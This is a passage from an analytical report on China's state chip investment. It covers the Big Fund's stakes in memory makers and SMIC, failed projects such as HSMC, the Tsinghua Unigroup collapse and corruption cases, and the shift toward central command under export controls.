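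The profits are recent and owe much to the market. YMTC earned only about 2 billion yuan in total from 2023 to 2025, then 33.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, because building AI data centres had caused a worldwide shortage of memory. Its gross margin was 77 percent, against 79 percent at South Korea's SK Hynix and 74 percent at the American firm Micron. Companies that had received no money from the Big Fund were doing just as well from the same shortage. The state can, however, take credit for the fact that YMTC was still operating, with full factories, when prices rose.

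### Where the three big producers stand

YMTC's first two production phases can process about 160,000 wafers a month, and a third, due to start production by the end of 2026, is designed to add 100,000. The research firm Counterpoint, cited by Caixin Global, estimates that YMTC supplied 14 percent of the world's flash memory in the second quarter of 2026, ranking third by volume behind Samsung and SK Hynix. Caixin says YMTC ranks lower by revenue because it sells mostly to makers of consumer goods, which pay less than data centres. The prospectus, using another firm's data for the first quarter, ranks it third by both volume and revenue.

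CXMT, based in Hefei, makes DRAM, the working memory that processors use. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have long held more than 90 percent of that market. CXMT is now fourth, with 7.67 percent of sales in the last quarter of 2025, according to 王 (2026), *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储*. It earned 24.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, on revenue eight times that of a year earlier. In July it raised 66.6 billion yuan in the STAR Market's largest share offering to date, almost half of what the Big Fund raised in phase one. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, describes both memory makers as once loss-making champions lifted by the AI boom.

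Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, was another early investment. Phase one put 16.7 billion yuan into its northern and southern subsidiaries. By 2022 SMIC was making simple chips at 7 nanometres, a label for a manufacturing generation (smaller numbers mean finer patterns). It used older machines and multi-patterning, which builds up a fine pattern in several passes. TechInsights' *China's Chipmakers* (February 2025) concluded that export controls had stalled SMIC's progress beyond 7 nanometres.

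SMIC's market value is higher than its profits justify. ChangXin's listing announcement (2026) puts it at 1.4 trillion yuan in July 2026, about a tenth that of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading foundry. But the price-to-earnings ratios in the same document, 278 for SMIC and 37 for TSMC, imply that TSMC earned some 70 times as much in 2025. Investors may expect SMIC to grow fast, or they may trust the state to protect China's main foundry. Either way, SMIC's share price is a poor measure of how well it makes chips.

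### The 40 and 70 percent targets

*Made in China 2025*, a 2015 industrial plan, called for China to supply 40 percent of the chips it used by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. TechNode reports that a 2019 revision raised the 2020 target to 58 percent and added a target of 80 percent for 2030. China was nowhere near meeting the 2020 target when planners raised it, within about a year of the deadline.

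The government has not published a chip self-sufficiency rate, and outside estimates measure different things. Nikkei Asia's *‘Made in China’ chip drive falls far short of 70% self-sufficiency* cites private research that put the rate at 16 percent early in the decade, and TechNode gives the same figure for 2021. For 2024, TrendForce (2026) cites a Nikkei report of 33 percent, while The Korea Times (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of 14 percent.

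| Estimate | Year | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNode | 2021 | Chips made inside China, as a share of the chips China uses | 16% |
| Nikkei, in TrendForce | 2024 | Chinese companies' share of domestic supply | 33% |
| Goldman Sachs, in The Korea Times | 2024 | Domestic suppliers' share of Chinese demand, by value | 14% |

The first definition depends on where a chip is made, so it includes the flash memory that Samsung makes in Xi'an. A definition based on ownership excludes Samsung but may include chips that a Chinese company designs and a Taiwanese foundry makes, which would be no help in an embargo. The rate also depends on the total that domestic chips are measured against. Many of the chips China buys are exported inside phones and computers, and an estimate that excludes them will show a higher rate.

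The Chinese share is lower when measured by value than by units, because Chinese companies mostly sell cheap chips and the country imports the expensive ones. Chinese output reached a record 484.3 billion chips in 2025, up 85 percent from 2020, but that total counts a simple washing machine chip the same as an AI processor.

The 16 percent share can't be compared with either the 14 or the 33 percent share, because each comparison mixes two definitions. The 2024 figures also predate the best months of the memory boom. Still, China is far from 70 percent under any definition, and Goldman expects it to reach only about 37 percent by 2030. The targets were probably never realistic. Ding Wenwu, then head of the Big Fund, had warned that cutting corners was unrealistic.

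### Did funded companies do better?

A company may grow after the fund invests simply because the whole industry is growing. Most studies of the Big Fund deal with this through a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in funded companies) − (change in similar unfunded companies)

If research spending rises from 10 to 16 at funded companies and from 10 to 13 at the others, the method's estimate of the fund's effect is 3, the difference between the two increases.

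Zhang and Zheng (2021), in *国家产业投资基金与企业创新*, studied listed Chinese companies from 2009 to 2019. They found that the fund significantly raised spending on innovation and had a clear effect on innovation results, mainly in large companies, in capital- and technology-intensive industries, and in cities with well-educated workers. A narrower study of listed chip companies from 2009 to 2021, *国家产业投资基金的创新激励效应研究* (2024), compares companies that received money at different times. It finds more substantive innovation in the companies the fund bought into, and attributes this to easier credit and closer supervision of managers who might otherwise chase short-term profits.

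*“弯道超车”* (2024) finds that productivity rose, most of all in small and badly governed companies. *国家产业投资基金与企业价值*, by Luo, Song and Xie, finds that companies' market value rose. *国家大基金对中国人工智能芯片产业创新绩效的影响* (2024) uses patents from 268 cities between 2008 and 2021, and finds that the fund increased the number and quality of patents on AI chips.

These studies agree on the direction of the effect but differ on which companies benefited. Zhang and Zheng find it mostly in large companies, whereas *产业投资基金能够激励企业技术创新吗？* (2024) finds it stronger in small and young ones. Their samples differ, and money could plausibly help both a small company that cannot borrow and a large one that is building a factory. But if the answer depends this much on the sample, it offers little guidance on whom to fund next. The results are also statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effects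 could still be small.

The studies of listed companies have two more serious problems. First, the fund's managers were trying to pick companies that were about to do well. If they succeeded, those companies would have outgrown similar ones even without the money, and the method would wrongly attribute that growth to the fund. Second, although these studies are the best statistical evidence, they leave out the fund's most important investments and so cover only the smaller part of what it did. YMTC and CXMT were not listed companies during those years, and SMIC joined the Shanghai exchange only in 2020.

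Cheng and colleagues avoid part of the selection problem by studying cities instead of companies. They compare cities that relied heavily on subsidies before the Budget Law changed with cities that did not. Each extra percentage point in a city's earlier subsidy rate led to 0.4 percent more government venture investment after 2014. A 1 percent rise in exposure to the reform reduced the number of new companies by 0.08 percent, but the new companies had more capital, and patents and citations increased. Private venture investment also rose. This is fairly good evidence that buying shares in companies works better than the subsidies it replaced. But the study covers all government venture funds and does not test whether the Big Fund chose its investments well.

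Kajitani, Chen and Mitsunami (2022), in *How Do Industrial Guidance Funds Affect the Performance of Chinese Enterprises?*, judge guidance funds in manufacturing partly by sales and profit margins, which are harder to inflate than patent counts. A related VoxEU column cites data that cast doubt on the funds' ability to raise money and on their value to the companies they back. It argues that a low return might be acceptable in exchange for innovation, but may not be if the money barely changes the company.

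### Real factories, missing tools

Critics say the fund spread its money too thinly. Sayari's *Inside China’s Largest Semiconductor Investment Fund* counts more than 3,000 companies in which the fund owns shares, in dozens of countries and in businesses as far from chips as real estate. Most of those holdings must be small or indirect, because the large sums were concentrated. By TechNode's figures, YMTC, SMIC and the Shanghai foundry HLMC together took between 30 and 34 percent of the money raised in phase one. Waste was worse among local governments, which Randall thinks may have lost billions of yuan on chips. The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* calls the whole model disappointing because of fraud and corruption. That judgment is hard to reconcile with the fact that two Chinese memory makers are among the world's top four in their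 markets.

A more serious criticism is that the fund neglected equipment. Phase one put about 2 billion yuan into it, and phase two about half a billion by mid-2022. The Dutch toolmaker ASML spent the equivalent of 17.7 billion yuan on research in 2021 alone. Phase two put little more into materials. One of the 2006 megaprojects also paid for tools through grants, but the fund had far more to spend and put nearly all of it elsewhere. In 2022, the United States cut off the machines that the fund's largest investments depended on.

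Chinese toolmakers are still far behind their foreign competitors. TrendForce describes a roadmap for 2026–30, proposed by 13 industry executives, that calls for building and testing 7-nanometre production lines using only Chinese equipment. SMIC had already reached 7 nanometres by 2022 with the help of foreign machines, so the executives hope Chinese tools will be ready to attempt the same thing eight years later.

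Part of the explanation may be that money helps more with some problems than with others. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* finds that Chinese companies advanced most in industries that need a great deal of capital, have a large, often state-supported market, or have no established world leader. Memory meets the first two conditions. Advanced chipmaking tools have a very strong leader, and catching up depends on suppliers and experience that a shareholder cannot just buy. Given YMTC's results in flash memory, Tom's Hardware goes too far in placing China decades behind the global chip industry as a whole, though that estimate is easier to justify for the most advanced tools.

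### The sales of 2026

Phase one was meant to invest until 2019 and sell its stakes by 2024. It is running late, although the plan allowed it to keep some stakes longer. Early in 2026 it began a series of sales, with the chip designer Anlogic among the first companies affected. Caixin Global's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) attributes the sales to the earlier phases reaching the end of their planned lives. In May the fund sold 1 percent of the wafer maker National Silicon Industry Group and 1 percent of the materials firm Darbond, keeping about 12.9 and 11.9 percent (Qianlong's *大基金出手！沪硅产业、德邦科技等遭减持* (2026)). In September it announced plans to sell up to 1 percent of Empyrean, a maker of chip-design software in which it held 6.97 percent (第一财经's *华大九天：国家集成电路产业投资基金拟减持不超1%股份* (2026)).

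These sales are small. National Business Daily's *芯原股份，遭国家大基金减持！* (2026) reports that on 31 August the fund sold 494,700 shares in VeriSilicon, which designs custom chips for other companies, and reduced its stake to 5 percent. At the next day's price, the shares it sold were worth about 95 million yuan and the shares it kept about 5 billion. VeriSilicon had lost 612 million yuan in the first half of the year, but its share price had risen 40 percent since January on orders for AI chips, so the fund can evidently profit from a company that is still losing money.

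The fund has stayed invested in the industry while selling some of its shares. It cut its listed holding in SMIC from 8.08 to 7.99 percent in May, and a month later a buyout made it the foundry's third-largest shareholder, according to *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026). No existing shareholder will sell in YMTC's offering. While phase one was reducing its stake in VeriSilicon, a phase-three investment vehicle had already helped VeriSilicon buy another chip company, Pixelworks Shanghai.

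## Failed chip projects and corruption cases, 2017 to now

### The factory in Dongxihu

Wuhan, the home of Yangtze Memory, had another big chip project, the Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC). It started in 2017 with a plan to spend about $18.5 billion on factories in the city's Dongxihu district. HSMC promised to process 30,000 wafers a month at 14 nanometres and later to make China's first 7-nanometre chips, according to TechNode's *HSMC promised China’s first 7 nm chips. It didn’t go well* (2020). Building began in early 2018, but the factory never produced a chip.

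The district government was putting billions of yuan of public money into HSMC, so it should have been the first to check the backgrounds of the people behind it. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) found little public information about two of them, who were almost unknown in the chip industry. ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist* calls the promoters scammers with high-school educations, though this is a journalist's judgment rather than a court's. Even if the district didn't suspect fraud, it only had to ask what chips these people had made before.

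Hubei province then endorsed HSMC by listing it among its biggest investment projects in 2017 and 2018 and naming it a key construction project in 2018 and 2019. Lists of the biggest projects rank them by planned spending, so HSMC could get onto one by announcing a large enough investment.

The company also hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former chief technology officer of Taiwan's TSMC, as chief executive. He was one of the most respected engineers in the industry, and his appointment gave the founders credibility. Chiang later described the experience as a nightmare, Leng reports in *China's semiconductor dream takes a hit*. The local government also boasted that HSMC's Dutch lithography machine was the most advanced ever brought into China. Caixin's *Wuhan Gives Up on Troubled $18.5 Billion Chipmaking Project* (2021) cites analysts who said it was one of several machines in the country that could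 make 7-nanometre chips.

HSMC's trouble became public through a land dispute. In 2019 a Wuhan court barred the company from using about 220,000 square metres of its site for three years. Evertiq reports that the project could not apply for central government funding because its preparations were insufficient. The requirement for adequate preparation seems to have been the only safeguard that worked, and it protected central government money but not Wuhan's.

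On 30 July 2020 the district reported a "huge funding gap" and warned that the project could stall at any time. It blamed the pandemic's effect on capital markets, although HSMC's problems had begun the year before. After local newspapers covered the report, the district deleted it from its website. So officials noticed the failure and described it fairly accurately, but then tried to keep it from the public.

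A district-owned company took full control of HSMC that November. Officials considered finding new investors and a more modest plan, then gave up, and the last employees lost their jobs in February 2021. According to KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips*, the authorities did not explain what had happened to the billions of yuan in public money.

Local officials had little reason to scrutinize projects more closely at the start. An official gets credit for an investment agreement on the day of signing, but it takes years to find out whether a chip factory works, and by then the official may have another post. Syd Lin, a director at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, told The Young Reporter that local tax breaks and subsidies attract people who present themselves as industry experts, inflate a project's value and may sell it on. They do best where local officials know least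 about chips. Wuhan's state investors had been funding a working chip plant since 2006, but that experience evidently did not protect the city's Dongxihu district.

### How Tsinghua Unigroup borrowed too much

Unlike HSMC, Tsinghua Unigroup, the largest founding shareholder of Yangtze Memory, had working products, customers and thousands of engineers. It failed because of how it paid for them.

Zhao Weiguo, an electronic engineering graduate of Tsinghua University, bought into Unigroup in 2010 through a private investment company and became its chairman. The university's holding company was the other main shareholder. Qin (2025) describes Unigroup's expansion in *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence*. Unigroup bought two Chinese designers of phone chips, Spreadtrum and RDA, for 16.2 billion yuan. In 2015 it paid $2.5 billion for 51 percent of the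 network equipment maker H3C, and in 2018 it paid about 17.4 billion yuan for Linxens, a French maker of chip connectors. Unigroup's assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019.

Much of the money came from loans and bonds that fell due well before the investments could earn enough to repay them. A company that finances itself this way has to keep borrowing to repay old debts. It can fail when lenders stop lending, even if its factories are sound.

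Several institutions could have objected:

- **The university** was a major shareholder and had lent the group its name. Its backing made borrowing easier.
- **Lenders** seem to have relied on that backing more than on Unigroup's accounts. The university began to withdraw in 2018, and from March 2019 Unigroup could not sell new bonds.
- **The state-assets regulator** sent an encouraging signal. Its chairman visited Unigroup the day after it announced the Linxens purchase and discussed how the state and companies could work together on chips, according to South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*.
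- **The Big Fund** had invested in Unigroup and was also its business partner. A leasing company tied to the fund shared a joint venture with a Unigroup subsidiary, as Qian (2022) reports in *Three Execs at National IC Fund Manager Are Probed*. Zhao became a director of the venture in 2016, and Lu Jun, the head of the fund's management company, joined its board in 2018.

A joint venture makes it harder for an investor to tell a partner to stop borrowing, though it is not evidence of wrongdoing. Antonia Hmaidi of the Berlin research institute MERICS told the newspaper that companies like Unigroup had come to expect "an endless supply of money" and to invest it without making sound decisions.

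Unigroup defaulted in November 2020 with more than 200 billion yuan of debt, and a court-ordered restructuring began in July 2021. Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital, a state-owned investor, won the bidding in a deal that AVCJ's *China investigates Sino IC Capital executives* puts at $9.5 billion. Zhao complained publicly that the plan undervalued the group. The old shareholders had exited by 11 July 2022, and the authorities took Zhao away five days later.

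The restructuring kept the main businesses going. Yangtze Memory passed to other state investors, and the phone-chip and network companies continued under new owners. Although the state did not stop the default or rescue the shareholders, it kept the engineers and factories together, which mattered more for chip policy.

### The conviction of Zhao Weiguo

On 14 May 2025 a court in Jilin, in the north-east, convicted Zhao of three crimes. Cui (2025), in *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement*, gives the court's findings:

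- **Embezzlement.** From 2018 to 2021, Zhao conspired with an associate, Li Luyuan, so that a company Li controlled could cheaply buy property that Unigroup should have bought. This took more than 470 million yuan from the state.
- **Illegal profits for relatives and friends.** From 2014 to 2021, Zhao handed profitable business to Li and others, or overpaid Li's companies for managing construction. The state lost more than 890 million yuan.
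- **Harming a listed company.** In 2019, Zhao had a listed company rent out projects to a firm Li managed at far below the market price, which cost it more than 46 million yuan.

The court sentenced Zhao to death with a two-year reprieve, which normally becomes life imprisonment, and confiscated all his personal property. It cited as mitigating factors his confession, his disclosure of crimes investigators had not known about, and the return of everything he had embezzled.

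By Qin's account, these charges mainly concerned a technology park in Tongzhou and the buildings that support Yangtze Memory's plant. The purchases that made Zhao famous were not part of the case. Property deals were probably easier to abuse than chip purchases, because a construction manager's fee attracts less attention than a foreign takeover. Some of the work also allegedly avoided public bidding, the usual check on whether a price is fair. The abuse went on for seven years around the Big Fund's most successful investment, but it did not stop the plant from making memory chips.

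### The investigations of 2022

In July 2022 the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party's anti-corruption body, began a series of investigations into the Big Fund and its management company, Sino IC Capital. In its notices, the commission usually accused people of "serious violations of discipline and laws", which generally means corruption, without specifying what they had done. The commission can hold people for months outside the court system before passing them to prosecutors. It can also expel them from the Party, which is a political penalty, not a criminal conviction.

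| Person | Position | Public accusation | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao Weiguo | Former chairman of Unigroup | Three crimes, described above | Convicted in May 2025 |
| Lu Jun | Head of Sino IC Capital, 2014–20 | Bribery, embezzlement and abuse of position | Expelled from the Party in January 2023; awaiting trial in 2026 |
| Ding Wenwu | Former president of the Big Fund | Serious violations, without details | Awaiting trial in 2026 |
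| Wang Wenzhong | Partner at a sub-fund in Shenzhen | No details published | None known |
| Ren Kai | Vice-president of Sino IC Capital | No details published | None known |
| Yang Zhengfan | Deputy head of an investment division | Serious violations, without details | None known |
| Liu Yang | Former head of an investment division | Serious violations, without details | None known |
| Du Yang | Former director of Sino IC Capital | Serious violations, without details | None known |
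| Diao Shijing | Former co-president of Unigroup | None; taken away during the Zhao investigation | Released |

Zhao is the only person in the table with a known conviction. Among the others, Lu is the subject of the most detailed Party statement. Cao reports in *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft* that the Party accused Lu of buying and decorating company properties for personal enjoyment and accepting gifts that could have influenced official decisions. Prosecutors then took over the case. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026) describes Lu and Ding as still awaiting trial, more than three years after the investigations began.

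Cao noted in January 2023 that the authorities had disclosed no results for Ding, Wang or Ren. No later news seems to have emerged about Wang, Ren or the three managers the commission named in August 2022. These cases may have ended in unpublicized convictions, Party penalties or no action. An industry insider told Qian that the investigations were probably connected, but the authorities have not confirmed this.

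Others returned to work after being detained. Chen Datong, who co-founded the camera-chip maker OmniVision in California and later ran the investment firm Hua Capital, was detained for about eight months and released in March 2023. A government official quoted in Today in the Markets' *China frees top chip investor to bolster semiconductor efforts* attributed the release to the technology conflict with the United States. If the official is right, the leadership needed Chen's knowledge badly enough to let it affect a corruption case.

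Xie Haihua, the chairman of the materials firm Darbond, disappeared for eight months while assisting an unspecified investigation, then resumed the job. The company had received no documents about the case, according to Jiang's *Chairman of China’s ‘little giant’ in chip materials returns after 8-month absence*. Being taken away is therefore very weak evidence of wrongdoing.

### Few managers and weak checks

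Sino IC Capital was the sole manager of the Big Fund's first phase, so a small group decided where all of that money went. Private investors also saw an investment from the fund as a sign of Beijing's approval, so companies rushed to offer its managers directorships and financial incentives. One of those managers, Yang Zhengfan, sat on the boards of at least ten listed chip companies.

A board seat is a normal way for an investor to supervise a company, and Yang's board seats are not proof of wrongdoing. But nobody can examine ten companies closely while also choosing new investments, and a manager who has gained from a company's success has less reason to tell the fund that something is wrong.

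The management company's own shareholders could have watched its managers. The largest known shareholder, with 45 percent in 2020, was the investment arm of China Development Bank, a state bank. Caixin's *Head of Firm That Runs National Chipmaking Investment Fund Steps Down* (2020) reports that when Lu stepped down that year, a vice-president of the investment arm took over and Lu prepared to return to the bank. The management company was thus drawing its leaders from the same staff as the shareholder that could have overseen it. Caixin's *Corruption Parade at China Development Bank Gets Longer* (2021) describes a series of corruption cases among the bank's own senior people.

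Outside experts often had ties to the companies they judged. Chen was an independent member of the fund's investment committee, but Hua Capital had also received money from the fund. Diao had been a senior official in the industry ministry, where Ding was a colleague, before moving to Unigroup. Both arrangements may have been proper. China had few people who understood both chips and investing, and most of them already had a stake in the industry. The 863 Program had the same problem with its reviewers, and funding larger projects did not increase the number of independent experts.

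Local governments made the problem worse. By 2019, government-backed chip funds across China had reached almost 500 billion yuan, according to an industry association estimate in South China Morning Post's *China’s state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal*. Each city needed people who could tell a serious proposal from one like HSMC's, and there were probably too few of them even for the central fund.

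A Caixin editorial, summarized in China Policy's *nudging private investment toward chip self-sufficiency amid corruption and market concerns*, blames corruption at the fund on badly designed internal incentives. It recommends better pay and evaluation, and recruiting more people from the market. Higher pay might reduce the temptation to take favours, but it would not help a manager's superiors identify bad investments. The fund replaced Ding with Zhang Xin, another official from the industry ministry.

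### How much was lost

The state has published no total for money lost to corruption in the chip programmes. Zhao's case provides the only firm figures, which add up to about 1.4 billion yuan. The first two phases of the Big Fund raised 342.9 billion, so the comparison is:

1.4 ÷ 342.9 = about 0.4 percent

This is a guide to scale, not an estimate of the fund's losses. The money came out of Unigroup and a listed company, and the court recovered the embezzled part. The fund's share of the damage is unknown. There are no public sums for Lu or Ding, and investigators rarely find everything.

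Waste is even harder to measure. HSMC planned to spend $18.5 billion, but most of that money never arrived. Unigroup's 200 billion yuan of debt paid for companies that still had value. The new owners put up $9.5 billion, less than a third of that debt, but creditors may also recover money later or in other forms. Still, a loss of only 5 percent on the debt would be about 10 billion yuan, seven times the amount the court attributed to Zhao's crimes.

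Dan Pickard, an American trade lawyer quoted by the South China Morning Post, said China had recognized that misappropriation was keeping its huge investments from earning adequate returns. The Unigroup figures suggest that bad lending and overexpansion did more damage than theft. Prosecuting a chairman for theft does little to stop banks from lending to reckless companies because they expect the state to rescue the borrowers.

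### What corruption says about capacity

Evidence beyond the arrests also supports the view that concentrated money invites theft and misdirection. Chinese companies supplied 15.1 percent of the country's chip market when the Big Fund began and 15.7 percent five years later, according to the research firm IC Insights. Sayari found that more than half of the fund's indirect holdings had names with no obvious connection to chips, though a name is weak evidence of what a company does. Investigators reportedly acted amid official anger that tens of billions of dollars had produced no major breakthrough.

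The market-share comparison stops in 2019, before Yangtze Memory and CXMT had become large producers, which is too early to judge the investments. By 2021, sales across China's chip industry had passed 1 trillion yuan, more than three times the 2014 figure. The fund kept investing while several of its former managers were under investigation, and a third phase worth 344 billion yuan followed in 2024. The losses look tolerable if the aim was a few large chipmakers that could survive an embargo.

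The results support the second reading better, but it depends on the state having money to spare and time to recover. The checks worked late. Bond buyers stopped lending to Unigroup more than three years before the Party's investigators took Zhao away, and a land dispute exposed HSMC before its sponsors did. The leadership showed real capacity by removing the people in charge of its main chip fund within a few months and carrying on, but it had left them largely unchecked for eight years.

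Executives told Today in the Markets that Chen's detention had also frightened people across the industry, especially those with American passports, whom new US rules were already forcing to choose between their citizenship and their jobs. Some quit for fear of being detained. Such departures weaken a chip programme that depends on people with foreign experience.

Investors who spoke to Caixin expect the third phase to be more cautious after the crackdown and to focus on materials, equipment and other technologies that China cannot easily buy. These expectations conflict, because equipment makers are slow to show results, and a manager who has seen colleagues detained has good reason to prefer investments that nobody will question.

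## The return to central command in chips, 2018 to now

### What the export controls changed

In 2014 a Chinese chip factory could buy most of the machines its foreign competitors used, so the Big Fund could neglect Chinese toolmakers without hurting the factories it owned. Washington restricted this access in stages. In 2018 it began pressing the Dutch government to keep ASML from selling EUV lithography machines to China. ASML has never sold one to a Chinese customer, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in December 2020, and in 2022 it extended the restrictions to China's whole advanced chip industry. The controls also came to cover some of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

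DUV and EUV machines differ mainly in the light they use. A common type of DUV uses a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV uses 13.5 (Lee 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines in fewer steps. The best DUV machines use immersion, which puts a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. SMIC relies on these machines for multi-patterning at 7 nanometres, and each extra exposure adds a risk of misaligning the pattern.

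Before the controls, a factory manager who bought an inferior Chinese machine risked output for the sake of national policy. After the controls, the manager also had to consider that the next foreign machine might never arrive. Linghao Bao, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, said the controls had made companies more willing to look for Chinese alternatives (Lim, 2024, *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development*).

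Since the end of 2025, Beijing has also required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of the equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Chinese tools made up 35 percent of purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. In lithography their share was only 18 percent, and most of those tools were for older or simpler work. Because the rule guarantees Chinese toolmakers some customers, a rising Chinese share will now be weaker evidence that the tools are good.

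The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would also ban the servicing of immersion lithography machines that SMIC, Huawei and the main memory makers already own. China makes all its advanced chips with these ASML machines, so its leadership has good reason to hurry.

### The new-type whole-of-nation system

Xi's new-type whole-of-nation system depends on companies much more than the original did. China's five-year plans have for years promised to combine "an effective market with a capable government", in a DigiChina contributor's translation. The plan for 2026–30 gives companies a larger part than its predecessor did. Ben Murphy, a translator at Georgetown University, quotes passages that offer them more say in national decisions on major technology projects. On state-funded projects, leading companies also get more freedom to choose the technical route, their partners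 and how to spend the money.

Under Mao, the Central Committee could simply order a ministry to hand over its workers. In the new system, the Party still picks the goal and can still give orders to state institutes. With private companies, it relies more on grants, share purchases and guaranteed buyers, and a company can in principle refuse. Murphy reads the new emphasis on companies as an admission that too much Chinese research happens in state laboratories and too little reaches the market. Murphy also finds that the plan lacks details, such as who decides which companies get data from state projects.

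The space programme shows how the state might combine the two parts. Burke's *Space Sector is Test Bed for New Whole-of-Nation System* describes a restructuring that brings the crewed and robotic Moon programmes closer together and sets up a separate office to support and regulate commercial space companies. Burke expects better coordination but warns that the new offices could make the organization more complex.

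The plan calls for "decisive breakthroughs" in core technologies. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that officials drafted the previous plan before most of the chip controls, and finds the new one much more concerned with removing bottlenecks. But Pan and Chen, reporting for Reuters, point out that the new plan never mentions lithography machines. It calls only for better advanced manufacturing and faster development of key equipment, materials and components. The government had badly missed its published chip targets by 2025, and may not want to publish another for a project it is trying to keep secret.

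Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China doubts that more state direction would help much. Schaefer considers advanced chipmaking now an engineering problem and thinks the state can do little more to speed up the research.

### Ding Xuexiang's commission

The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body created in 2023, is the closest thing China now has to Zhou Enlai's committee of 1962. Reuters describes its head, Ding Xuexiang, as a confidant of Xi Jinping and reports that state media have said Ding runs the country's chip strategy. Ding outranks every minister, which should make it harder for a ministry to hold back people or equipment.

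It is hard to tell whether the commission uses this authority as Zhou did. Historians can trace many of the orders Zhou's committee gave, but no comparable orders about chips from Ding's commission seem to be public.

The people who run China's chip companies were evidently not satisfied. In March 2026 a journal of the national association of scientists and engineers put online an article signed by Wang Yangyuan, a co-founder of SMIC, as first author, and by the heads of Yangtze Memory, the toolmaker Naura and the design-software firm Empyrean. heise's *Lithography systems* quotes their description of the industry as "small, scattered and weak". TrendForce reports that they counted about 3,600 chip design firms, more than 180 makers of factory equipment and over 100 developers of design software.

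The executives used ASML as their example. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, and ASML's contribution is to make them work together. The executives wanted the government to create a Chinese ASML with the power to allocate money and people across institutions, and they called this urgent. The commission was by then three years old and had not solved the problem. The executives had a stake in their advice, since they also recommended mergers, in which the largest companies would probably absorb the others.

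### Big Fund phase three

The government announced the third phase of the Big Fund in May 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) in pledged capital. That is slightly more than the first two phases combined, and Lim compares it to the $53 billion that the American CHIPS Act offered to chipmakers. The Finance Ministry has the largest stake, and other investors include state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments.

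The fund began operating on 31 December 2024 with an initial 93 billion yuan to invest, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts Big Fund III spending*. The company that managed the earlier phases also manages this one, although the 2022 investigations had removed several of its leaders. The fund mainly aims to help Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment and materials, which the first two phases mostly passed over.

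TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) divides its known investments into three groups:

- **Equipment and materials.** This has been the most active group. The investments go through Guotou Jixin, a sub-fund with 71 billion yuan, whose first disclosed deal was a commitment of up to 450 million yuan to Piotech Jianke, as TrendForce's *China's "Big Fund III" Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025) describes. Piotech Jianke develops machines that stack and bond memory chips for AI processors. The sub-fund also took 25 percent of Nantong Crystal, which TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Invested in Lithographic Material Related Company* (2025) identifies as a lithography-materials business.
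- **Packaging and licensed designs.** The fund has disclosed only two deals, a 300-million-yuan purchase of 31.6 percent of Tiansui Xinyuan and an 18 percent stake in Anhui Juhe, which packages several small chips together as one.
- **AI chips.** The fund has backed YunSilicon, which makes networking chips, and two developers of AI processors.

The two sums in this list total 750 million yuan, about 0.2 percent of 344 billion. Other deals have no published price and some may be secret, so actual spending could be much higher. Still, the caution and the focus on equipment fit what investors predicted after the corruption cases. The list contains no maker of lithography machines.

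The fund's largest recent transaction added nothing to this spending. SMIC wanted the 49 percent of its Beijing subsidiary that it did not already own, and it paid in new shares:

547 million shares × 74.2 yuan = about 40.6 billion yuan

Cao (2026) reports that SMIC completed the deal in June 2026, and that it was the largest acquisition on record on Shanghai's STAR Market and made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder. But the fund's phase one held its stake in the subsidiary, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026). Phase one only swapped that stake for one in the parent company.

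The price valued the subsidiary at almost twice its book value, and the plant makes chips on mature processes (Caixin Global (2025)). Cao takes the deal as a sign that Beijing still relies on the fund to pay for both expansion and consolidation. The deal is better evidence of consolidation, since it gave SMIC full ownership of its Beijing plant but no new cash or ability to make finer chips.

Beijing is also encouraging other state investors to invest in chips. In July 2026 the state-owned insurer China Life announced a 5 billion yuan chip fund, the same week the Party journal Qiushi published three commentaries calling for "patient capital" (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*).

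### The machine in Shenzhen

The clearest case of central command is a secret project to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine. Such a machine produces EUV light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into a plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius. Ordinary lenses would absorb the light, so the machine focuses it with mirrors that take months to make. ASML's most advanced model is about the size of a school bus, weighs 180 tons and costs around $250 million.

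In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a working prototype of an EUV lithography machine early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor because the engineers, after failing to match the size of ASML's machine, had built a much larger one to get more power. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted the machine to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project, who compared it to the Manhattan Project, thought 2030 was more realistic.

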